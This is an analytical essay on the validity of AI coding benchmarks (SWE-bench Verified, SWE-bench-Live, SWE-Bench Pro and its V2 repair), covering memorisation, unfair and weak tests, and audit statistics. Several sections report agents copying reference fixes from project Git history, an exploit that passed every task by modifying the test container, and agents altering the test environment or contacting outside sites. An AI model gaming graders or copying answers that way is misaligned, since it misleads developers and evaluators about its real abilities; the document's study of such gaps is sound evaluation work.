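They also gave eight models the lines just before each change and let them continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. But many changes are only a line or two, and some of those lines are predictable. Without the same test on new issues, we can't tell how many matches came from memory.

Chen and colleagues come closest to giving an estimate in points. They disguised each project so that a model would not recognise it, without changing how the program behaved. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (`QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`), reordered the functions within files and rewrote the code around the bug. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the real names, and they graded the result with the ordinary hidden tests.

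| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so it probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2. The agents needed many more steps to navigate the disguised projects. In one Django task, an agent wrote the same patch in both versions, but took 217 steps in the disguised project and 37 in the original.

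Misleading names might make any project harder to understand, whether or not the model has seen it before. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.3%) with the disguise and 19 without it. If the disguise had reduced its success by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could hide a drop that small. The number of steps the model took is better evidence, because it rose by 8% on the new issues and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

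The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore probably largely reflects familiarity with the whole project, not only with the fix. Some of the drop may also come from the strict tests, because an agent in a disguised project can no longer use the real naming habits to guess what the developers would have called a new function.

### Anthropic's case against recall

Anthropic looked for memorisation in Claude Mythos Preview and reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference fix and estimate the probability that the agent had memorised the fix. Identical comments counted as evidence of memorisation, as did identical code where other solutions were possible, but overlap that a competent programmer would produce independently was discounted. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of its models' attempts looked suspicious and recalculated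 the scores.

With a fairly strict setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks. Before the removal, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. Its lead did not shrink by more than 3.5 points on any of the three. Mythos Preview also improved on private benchmarks that could not have been in its training data. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

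This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than its predecessor. It is less informative about scores above 83.6%, because the check detects copied code. An agent that remembers only that Django has an option called `edit_only` can write everything else itself, and the check would not flag it. Anthropic did find some recall. In one task, the model wrote and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions of the reference fix, which would help it pass a narrow test. Anthropic also says its results are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks. Comparing the tasks that Anthropic removed with the 82 that OpenAI found faulty would show whether recall was concentrated in tasks with unfair tests.

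### Fresh issues with the same kind of tests

Another way to reduce recall is to use issues that are too recent for a model to have seen. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark built automatically and designed for monthly updates. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues posted between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold on both SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Verified, with identical settings.

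| Tasks | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2% |
| SWE-bench-Live, all tasks | 19.3% |
| SWE-bench-Live, 216 tasks from projects also in SWE-bench | 23.0% |
| SWE-bench-Live, 1,103 tasks from other projects | 18.9% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench, or adapted to its particular tasks. The small difference between the last two rows fits this, especially since the projects outside SWE-bench are smaller and should be easier to work in. But the large gap is between old and new tasks from the same projects, and those tasks differ in more than age. People screened SWE-bench Verified for vague issues and unfair tests, but not SWE-bench-Live. GPT-4o's score doubled between the original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified, even though all the tasks in both are old. The fixes in SWE-bench-Live are also large, averaging 103 changed lines with a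 median of 24. Screening and size could account for much of the gap even if the agents remembered none of the old fixes.

Comparing issues by date gives a cleaner test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but hardly any from early 2025. Its resolve rate changed little from one quarter's issues to the next and showed no clear trend. If occasional exposure to a fix on GitHub helped much, the older issues should have been easier. Recall may be a greater problem on SWE-bench Verified because so many people have copied and discussed its tasks, and because years of related documentation and later code have been available for training.

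Using new issues doesn't make the tests fairer. Zhang and colleagues took the hidden tests from the developers' pull requests and validated them in much the same way as SWE-bench did. A test like the one in pylint-4551 can still get through, and an agent that has never seen the fix can only guess what the test requires. Remembered fixes raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, while false rejections lower them. A benchmark of new issues removes only the first effect, so its scores may understate how many issues an agent can resolve.

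## Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which sells evaluation services to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 to address both remembered fixes and unfair tests. It chose code that those developers had reasons not to train on, and had people add to each task statement the details that its tests depend on. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Later that year, audits by the startup Datacurve and by OpenAI found that the tests for many of the benchmark's tasks still graded patches wrongly.

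### How Scale AI built the benchmark

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other projects, also with copyleft licences | Private, to check for overfitting later |
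| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from startups | Only the scores are public |

A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes software built on it must do so under the same terms. Scale AI's launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), says these terms make it highly likely that AI companies leave such code out of their training data. That depends on the companies' caution, since the code is still public and easy to collect. The commercial set is better protected because it uses startups' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, but this drop is not evidence that the model remembered public code from its training, because the startups' code may simply be harder to work with.

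The tasks are also larger and more varied than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded fixes of ten lines or fewer, and the reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. The public tasks use Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each project supplies at most about 100 tasks, so knowing one project well helps less than it does on SWE-bench.

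The team looked for pairs of consecutive versions of a project in which the newer one solved a problem, rather than starting from pull requests linked to issues. Many of these changes had no usable description. One came with only the words "enable vCard v4.0 contact import" and an issue number (vCard is a file format for contacts). A person expanded this into a full report with steps to reproduce the problem and a description of the expected behaviour.

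People then added two more texts. A list of requirements states what the tests will check, including the exact wording of any log message a test looks for. An interface section names the functions and classes that the tests call. One task was to make Open Library, an online catalogue of books, fetch missing details from Google Books. Its requirements specify which files the agent should change and what should happen if Google returns more than one match. Its interface section lists new functions such as `fetch_google_book`, with their inputs and outputs.

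The team ran the developers' tests several times to remove unreliable ones, and people dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The team didn't rewrite the remaining tests, so the added text had to make up for anything unfair in them.

GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the requirements and interfaces, but only 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to correct solutions that the tests reject, but some of it must have another cause, because a list of files and expected behaviours also makes a task easier to solve. They acknowledge that the full version measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification rather than how well it handles an ambiguous request. They also list relying on the developers' tests as a limitation.

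### Datacurve's audit

Datacurve sells training data for coding models. It published its audit in May 2026 to launch DeepSWE, a rival benchmark whose tasks and tests people write from scratch. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten configurations of leading models attempt each task three times, for 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared those judgments with the test results. VentureBeat reported the following figures.

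| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, but the judge called it wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Failed the tests, but the judge called it correct | 24.0% | 1.1% |
| Total disagreement | 32.5% | 1.4% |

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the reference fix moved some code into a new private helper function. An agent reasonably put the same logic directly where the program needed it, but failed because the tests tried to import the helper. The interface section was supposed to prevent this kind of failure.

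VentureBeat wrote that the tests "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time", but the 24% and the 8.5% must both be shares of all runs. If the 24% were r, the share of correct patches that fail, and the 8.5% were a, the share of wrong patches that pass, the overall share of wrong verdicts would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. The same article reports wrong verdicts in about a third of all runs, or 32%, which is roughly the sum of the two figures.

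On its own site, Datacurve reports "8% false positives and 25% false negatives" but does not say what the percentages are shares of. These slightly different figures also add up to about a third.

The tests' error rates depend on how many of the 900 runs passed. If half did, the judge considered 65.5% of the patches correct: the 50% that passed, minus the 8.5% that passed but it judged wrong, plus the 24% that failed but it judged correct. By its verdicts, the tests then rejected 37% of the correct patches (24 of every 65.5) and accepted 25% of the wrong ones (8.5 of every 34.5).

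| Runs that passed | Patches the judge called correct | Correct patches rejected (r) | Wrong patches accepted (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 37% | 25% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 32% | 35% |

Anyone who takes the published percentages as error rates will therefore think the tests are considerably better than Datacurve's data imply.

All of this assumes that the judge was right. *DeepSWE*, the write-up of a talk by a Datacurve engineer (Shi, 2026), notes that the company's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is not a measured error rate. The judge agreed with DeepSWE's own tests in 98.6% of runs, which suggests that it was not simply erratic. But some tasks may be easier to judge than others. When a task statement leaves something open, a lenient judge will accept patches that a stricter one would reject,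 and DeepSWE's tests were written to avoid such cases.

The 900 runs also cover only 30 tasks, so a single task with an impossible test could account for up to 30 wrong verdicts, or 3.3% of the total. If wrong rejections affected either every run of a task or none, the margin of error on the 24% would be about 15 percentage points either way. If they were independent of one another, it would be about 3 points. The true margin is between the two, so the audit is better evidence that wrong rejections are common than of their exact rate.

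Datacurve had a commercial interest in a poor result for SWE-Bench Pro, but it published its tasks, the agents' runs and its evaluation software, so others can check its work.

### Answers left in the project history

Datacurve also found that some agents had copied the reference fix. The SWE-Bench Pro containers held each project's full history, including the fix, so an agent could find it with an ordinary Git command. This is a failure of task validity, which better tests cannot prevent. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 copied the fix in more than 12% of their reviewed runs, and these runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied it in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. In his talk, Shi gave the same 25% and 18% as the share of runs in which the models tried to copy the fix, so these figures too have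 been reported with different denominators.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), independently confirmed the problem. CAIS replaced the history with a single starting version and blocked access to GitHub. In its own tests, which used a different scaffold from the developers', Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic reported. Copying therefore seems not to have inflated Anthropic's published score, though it may have inflated scores in Datacurve's runs. CAIS warns that more capable models may still find other ways around the task despite these changes.

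*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, describes another way to pass, an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-Bench Pro without solving a single task. It worked because the tests ran inside a container that the agent's patch could modify, and the grading program accepted the tests' output without verifying it.

The standard instructions for SWE-Bench Pro may also have lowered scores. They tell agents not to modify the tests, and agents seem to have taken this as a reason not to write any of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in more than 80% of their DeepSWE runs, but in only 28% and 18% of their SWE-Bench Pro runs. The tasks in the two benchmarks also differ, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. If it does discourage testing, some agents fail because they skipped a check they would normally have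 made.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI published its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark. An automatic filter first examined the statement, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 of them (39%) as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two separate ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the project's code. They could run the tests, study failed attempts, and check whether the surrounding code answered a question that the task statement left open. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision on whether the task was broken. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

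In the other audit, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the task's statement, tests and reference fix before looking at the filter's analysis, and referred disagreements for further investigation. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% lies between the two results.

The faults fell mainly into four types.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Typical effect |
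|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the implementation that the statement does not give | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified statement | The tests check requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests miss part of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading statement | The statement contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | Patches that follow the statement fail |

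OpenAI had called the first two types "narrow" and "wide" tests in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Misleading statements are a particular risk in a benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro, because each detail people add to a statement is another chance to get something wrong.

In OpenAI's example, the agent has to write a function, `to_markdown`, that turns each entry in a table of contents into a line of text with its parts separated by vertical bars. The task statement specifies the exact spacing. Its example for a chapter heading starts with one space, followed by `| Chapter 1 | 1`, but the hidden test requires two spaces before the first bar. Another example in the statement starts with two asterisks and one space, and the test again requires two spaces.

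An agent that follows the examples exactly will fail, even if the rest of its patch is right. If the statement had been vaguer, the test would only have been too strict, and an agent might have passed by copying the spacing used elsewhere in the project. The added detail instead leads careful agents to the wrong answer. Adding one space to each example would fix the task.

### Where OpenAI's reviewers disagreed

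In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements of why a task was broken overlapped with the fault types assigned in the agent review. This figure does not measure agreement on whether a task was broken. Overlap was more likely because the engineers often chose several labels for a task and could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view.

Agreement on whether the tasks were broken was high, at least in one respect, since "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. This may be partly because OpenAI did not include any tasks that the filter had cleared. The results therefore don't show how often the engineers would have found fault with an apparently sound task.

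The largest disagreement was over weak tests. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), low-coverage tests were the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review. OpenAI sees this as a sign that the agents were conservative and missed additional faults in tasks that had more than one. The filter may also have missed some weak tests, because it relied partly on failed attempts, which rarely reveal them.

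Nobody in either review looked at the other 445 tasks. Later work suggests that many of them also have faults. Aggarwal and Hu ran their two AI judges on all 731 tasks, and the judges flagged 35% as overly strict. That is higher than OpenAI's 30%, which covers all four types of fault. The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified as overly strict. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, the developers changed or removed 480 tasks (66%). A task can benefit from a repair without being unusable, so this count is naturally higher than a count of unusable tasks.

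Faults outside the flagged tasks would also help reconcile the two audits. Both are often summed up as "about a third", but Datacurve counted runs and OpenAI counted tasks. If wrong verdicts occurred only on the 27% to 34% of tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered broken, almost every run on those tasks would need a wrong verdict to reach Datacurve's 32.5%. That is unlikely, because a broken task can still give the right verdict, as when a bad patch fails an unfair test or a good patch passes a weak one. Either many wrong verdicts come from tasks that OpenAI did not flag, or Datacurve's sample or judge made the benchmark look worse than it is.

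OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Like Datacurve, OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best models. But anyone can verify faults like the one in the table-of-contents task by comparing the statement with the test.

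### How a model could score 80.3%

OpenAI notes that the top score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure comes from GPT-5 with a spending limit of $2 per task. When Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a higher reasoning setting, it scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% without it, so part of the rise reflects a larger budget rather than better models. R&D World (2026), in a table compiled from Anthropic's system card, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%. The Decoder gives 80.3% for Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

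OpenAI called a task broken when its result did not reliably show success or failure, and agents can still pass many such tasks. Scores can therefore exceed about 70%, which would be the maximum if nobody could pass a broken task. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so the model must have passed dozens of broken tasks even if it solved every sound one.

| Review | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Broken tasks passed if the model solved every sound one | If it solved 90% of the sound ones |
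|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 (28%) | 109 (55%) |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 (42%) | 153 (61%) |

Weak tests explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier. If the model passed all 69 tasks in which the engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault, it would need only 36 of the other 180 to reach 105. As on SWE-bench Verified, the model could have passed those 36 by guessing well, remembering the fix, or looking it up, here perhaps in the project's history.

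The score is harder to reconcile with Datacurve's figures. If the tests rejected between 32% and 43% of correct patches, as the table of error rates implies, even an agent that solved every task correctly would score 57% to 68%. That rejection rate cannot hold for a model that scores 80.3%. Newer models may be better at matching what the tests require, through skill or memorization. Datacurve's 30 tasks may also have been worse than average, or its judge may have accepted too many patches.

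Broken tasks matter even more when comparing models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on the same benchmark, 81 tasks behind Mythos 5. Each of OpenAI's reviews judged well over 81 tasks broken, so the total scores alone cannot show how much of the lead comes from better software engineering. Results for each task would show whether Mythos 5 still leads on the sound ones.

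## Repairing a benchmark task by task: SWE-Bench Pro V2

After its audit, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, which had made the benchmark, set out to fix it and released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026 with Reflection AI, a company that develops AI models. They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks, discarded 89, and left the other 251 alone apart from improvements to the shared grading program. The best agents now solve more than 99% of the remaining 642 tasks. The repair dealt thoroughly with tests that reject correct patches but did much less about tests that accept wrong ones.

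### Reading the tasks and reading the failures

The main audits came after two earlier rounds of corrections. In the second round, an automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 of the benchmark's 731 tasks passed. In the third round, engineers still confirmed faults in about 140 tasks, so more than 100 faulty tasks must have passed the earlier audit.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes two new audits that began the third round. In the first, an AI model compared each task's statement with its tests and reference fix, without running any code. It looked for tests that check something the statement leaves out, statements that contradict the tests or give away the solution, and changes in behaviour that no test covers. A person reviewed the results, and the audit flagged 161 tasks.

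The second audit started from failed attempts. The team ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in its developer's own scaffold and in a simpler one called mini-swe-agent. For each failure, an AI judge read the agent's steps, its patch, the tests and the grading log, and decided whether the fault lay with the agent or the task. It faulted the task if the tests had rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the task statement. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed.

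The first audit missed so many because the AI model was given only the reference fix, as OpenAI's raters were in 2024. A failed attempt provides another solution, but this helps only if the agent is capable, because a weak agent usually makes a real mistake before it reaches the detail on which the statement and the test disagree.

Examining failed attempts does not uncover weak tests or statements that give away the answer, because both help agents pass. The second audit also relied on only two models, so it would have missed an unfair test if both models happened to make the same choice as the developers.

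### Rulings and blind re-implementation

Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, then ruled on every flag. The work took 404 hours, about two hours per flagged task. For each claim, they recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the line that proved it. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. More than half of the rejected flags were for statements that supposedly gave away the solution. They edited the statements of 69 tasks and set aside 73 whose faults were in the tests, the grading files or the container.

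To check each edited statement, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the edited text alone. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

This is a much better check than asking raters to imagine other solutions, but it relies on a single attempt. If the tests still reject one in five correct solutions, a competent engineer's solution will pass four times out of five, leaving the fault unnoticed. The check also can't reveal tests that accept wrong solutions, because it only tries a good one.

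It is also unclear how many edits a second engineer checked. According to the paper's abstract, a second engineer verified every revised statement. But 116 of the 167 revised statements in the release came from a final review of the whole benchmark, and the paper's account of that review does not mention a second engineer.

### Why two thirds of the tasks changed

OpenAI had called about 30% of the tasks broken, but the team repaired or discarded 66%. Most of the difference comes from faults in the grading program and the containers, which account for 228 repaired tasks and 19 discarded ones. The team changed only the grading files in 223 of the repaired tasks.

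Many of these changes dealt with unreliable grading. For tasks in Go, the old program ran the whole project's tests, which sometimes took too long or used up the computer's memory. For some Python tasks, it started as many as 128 test processes at once and crashed before running any tests. Such faults can make a correct patch fail on one run and pass on the next. OpenAI's four types of fault all concern the statement or the tests, so its reviewers had no category for faults in how the tests were run.

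In the next largest group of tasks, the tests required something the statement did not mention. The team repaired 119 of these and discarded 22. It classed 34 tasks as having insufficient tests and discarded all but one. In 22 tasks the statement gave away the solution (18 repaired, 4 discarded), and in 15 it contradicted the tests (10 repaired, 5 discarded). The last 21 had no confirmed fault; the team reworded 15 and discarded 6.

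If we exclude the 223 tasks in which only the grading files changed and the 21 with no confirmed fault, 236 tasks remain, or 32% of the benchmark. This share is between the 27% and 34% from OpenAI's two reviews, but the totals could be similar even if the lists of tasks differ.

The audits missed many of the unstated requirements. Of the 119 repairs for such requirements, 94 came from the final review, at least 77 of those in tasks neither audit had flagged. Most of the additions were small, such as an exact value, the wording of a message or the order of a list, but leaving any of them out could cause a correct patch to fail.

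### An application's name and a shared file

One of the repaired tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for software with known security flaws. The agent had to make vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. Each application is a folder whose name ends in `.app`, and a file inside the folder normally contains the application's display name. The hidden test includes an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose display name cannot be read. The test passes only if vuls reports the name as `Sample`.

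The original statement required agents to keep names exactly as returned and trim only whitespace. Some agents therefore reported `Sample.app`, and others put the error text in the name field. No agent passed. The reference fix removes the `.app` ending, but this was not in the statement. The team added that vuls should use the folder's name without `.app` and leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems the team compared then passed the same test.

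The second example comes from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The statement and the test were sound, but the grading program failed correct patches. The agent had to replace an old setting with a new one. A correct patch also updates `advanced.yml`, a fixture (a file of sample data for the tests) that lists every available setting.

The hidden tests come with their own changes to `advanced.yml`. The old grading program tried to apply these changes to the agent's version of the file. Claude Opus 5 had already edited the file, so the changes could not be applied, and the program recorded a failure without testing the model's patch. This penalised agents for being thorough, since an agent that forgot to update the file would have avoided the problem.

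The new program first restores every file that the hidden tests need to change. With this correction, the same patch by Claude Opus 5 passes all eight tests. On the original benchmark, the old behaviour caused 44 failed runs in total across Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, a model with openly available weights.

### Editing statements and leaving tests fixed

The team edited the statements and left the tests unchanged, though it could have repaired the vuls task by making the test accept both names. A statement must mention any behaviour that the reference fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix achieves it.

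The paper's reason is that loosening a test to fit a statement changes what the benchmark measures. Adding a sentence to the statement also avoids a practical risk. Whoever loosens a test has to decide which other results are correct, and a mistake can let wrong patches through, as Aggarwal and Hu point out.

Under the rule, the team discarded some tasks that it might have saved by changing the tests. In one task from webclients, a collection of web applications, a function receives an `Element` according to the statement, but the test passes it a `Document`. The team would not change the test or rewrite the statement to match a faulty test, so it discarded the task. It also discarded tasks whose tests depend on incidental details of the developers' code, because describing those details in the statement would have given away the solution.

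Adding requirements to the task statement also changes what the benchmark measures, because the agent has less to work out about what a change involves. Such additions had already tripled GPT-5's score on the original benchmark, though part of that gain came from preventing unfair rejections.

Adding information to a task statement can weaken the test, depending on what the addition reveals. An agent cannot work out the exact wording of a message that the developers made up, so supplying it removes a guess but no diagnosis. A careful programmer might think of the numeric password in django-10973 without help. If the statement mentioned that case, the test would only measure whether the agent can follow an instruction. Most of the V2 additions seem to be harmless, like the message wording, but the paper gives no separate count of them.

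Some repairs made the agent's job harder. In a task from tutanota, an encrypted email service, the original statement identified the function and the block of code to change in it. The repaired version describes only which error the application should report when decryption fails, so the agent has to find the code to change itself. The team removed such hints from 18 tasks.

The team also deleted the instruction not to edit tests, which may have discouraged agents from writing their own. The new grading program undoes any changes to the tests instead.

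### Credit for copied solutions

During the second round of repairs, the team found that a leading model had copied the reference fix in 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked access to the source, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. The model could apparently solve about two thirds of the tasks without the copy, so an agent that copies a fix may not have needed it.

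Some of the 114 may have failed the second time by chance, since agents do not solve the same tasks on every run. But chance should also turn some failures into passes, and it cannot explain the imbalance in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate project that the V2 paper describes. In that project, blocking access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

In V2, agents work in isolation, and the team grades each patch in a clean copy of the project. A few agents had altered the environment in which the tests ran, and their patches passed there but failed in the clean copy. Even the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, contacted outside code sites in 5% of its runs when it was not isolated.

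These measures do not prevent a model from reproducing a memorised fix. All the fixes were public before the developers trained the models, and the paper lists memorisation as a limitation.

### Scores on the repaired tasks

The team tested 11 systems, each combining a model, a scaffold and a setting for how much the model reasons. It also selected 51 difficult tasks as a separate "Hard" set.

| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard set, 51 tasks |
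|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in V2, so the tests can have rejected at most four correct patches by this agent, or 0.6% of its attempts. The best score on the original benchmark was 80.3%, or 587 passes. Discarding faulty tasks cannot explain the whole rise from that score, because 587 passes would be only 91.4% of 642 tasks. The rest of the rise must come from the repairs and from differences between the agents.

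The result may slightly favor Claude Opus 5, because its failures helped the team find faults in the benchmark. The team was less likely to notice a test that rejects only the solutions other models tend to write. But repairs such as the one to the vuls task helped every system, and GPT-5.6 scored no higher than 95.5% even though the team also examined its failures.

The Hard set needs more caution. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, and experts then removed 3 of the 54 candidates. Of the remaining 51 tasks, 39 (76%) had their statements edited in the final review, after the selection, compared with at most 77 of the 591 tasks (13%) outside the Hard set. Many tasks had apparently looked hard partly because their statements were incomplete.

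The set still separates models that are close on the other tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are nearly tied on the remaining 591, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solved 30. However, if Gemini's failures helped select the Hard tasks, the set makes it look worse than a fresh set of equally difficult tasks would. Each task is worth about two points, so the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 is only three tasks.

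### The case for keeping a nearly solved benchmark

The paper gives several reasons to keep using V2. Near-perfect scores show that small score differences between the best systems are not evidence of different abilities. The benchmark still distinguishes between weaker systems, which make up most of those in use. Developers can also use it to check whether an update has broken their agent, since a failure on a task that every recent system solves deserves investigation.

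The fourth reason is that reliable tasks let researchers compare cost, speed and scaffolds. The team ran three models in three scaffolds each. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but its scores in the two were only 1.6 points apart. Inkling's score varied more, from 84.1% to 91.6% depending on the scaffold. That range is wider than the gap between Inkling and Claude Haiku 5.5 in the main results, so even on repaired tasks, a score reflects the scaffold as well as the model.

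These are good reasons to keep the benchmark for weaker systems and routine checks. The claim about the best systems depends on the tests, because two agents can both score 99% even if one often writes patches with errors the tests do not detect.

### The weak tests that remain

The team classed 34 tasks, 4.7% of the original benchmark, as having insufficient tests. One was another flipt task, in which the agent had to add a cache, which keeps recent results for quick reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed.

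Two other results suggest that the V2 team's count of 34 is far too low. OpenAI's engineers had judged weak tests to be the main fault in about 69 tasks. Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of the original tasks that some agent had solved, and in 97 of them (65%) the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. Some of the new tests were probably too strict. On SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the tasks with such tests reduced the number of affected tasks from 251 to 206. A similar reduction here would leave about 80 of the 97, more than twice as many as the V2 team found in all 731 tasks.

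Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, provide evidence that is less open to the objection that the tests are unfair. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each of the 731 original tasks, and 751 of the 1,462 attempts passed. An AI auditor then broke each task statement into requirements, looked for one that the model's patch might violate, and wrote a test for it. A failure counted only if the reference fix passed the test and a second AI reviewer, judging from the task statement and not the reference fix, agreed that the behaviour was required.

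The auditor overturned 219 of the 751 passes (29.2%), which lowered the resolve rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same procedure overturned only 7.6% of passes, compared with roughly 30% in audits that treated every difference from the reference fix as an error. The procedure therefore does not seem to reject patches too readily. The rate may be higher on SWE-Bench Pro because its task statements are longer and list many requirements that the developers never wrote tests for.

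With two attempts per task, the 219 overturned passes come from at least 110 tasks. Even if all 89 discarded tasks were among them, at least 21 would still be in V2. The team strengthened the tests for only one task, so most of these weaknesses probably remain, except where an edit removed the untested requirement. The AI auditor and reviewer may have made some mistakes, but 34 would be a realistic count only if they were wrong about most of the patches.

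The repair process was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong patches. The first audit looked for changed behaviour that no test covers, but a test can cover a behaviour without checking it properly. The second audit examined only failures. The team confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but that is the easiest wrong patch to detect. Nobody wrote plausible wrong patches to see whether they would pass, and the engineers did not write new tests for tasks they considered weak.

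High scores on V2 are therefore good evidence that its tests rarely reject correct patches, but much weaker evidence that the patches that pass are correct. If the tests still accept wrong patches at a rate close to what Yao and colleagues found, stronger tests could separate the leading agents' scores again without new tasks.

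## Detecting overly strict tests automatically

The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro spent about two hours on each flagged task. Aggarwal and Hu instead used two language models to look for overly strict tests, and the judging cost $94 in model usage. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. When the researchers loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. A November 2026 audit of a training collection found strict tests in more than half of the tasks judged. These figures seem hard to reconcile with METR's review, in which maintainers would have merged a rejected patch for only one of 27 issues.

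### Why strict tests are harder to find than weak ones

An auditor can show that a test is too weak by finding one wrong patch that passes it. Showing that a test is too strict is harder, because a patch that fails may be wrong or may be correct and unfairly rejected, and the test log can look the same in both cases. Someone has to compare the patch with the issue, which a user wrote in ordinary language and which usually leaves some details unspecified. This review takes a lot of work, so there are few confirmed examples for checking a detector.

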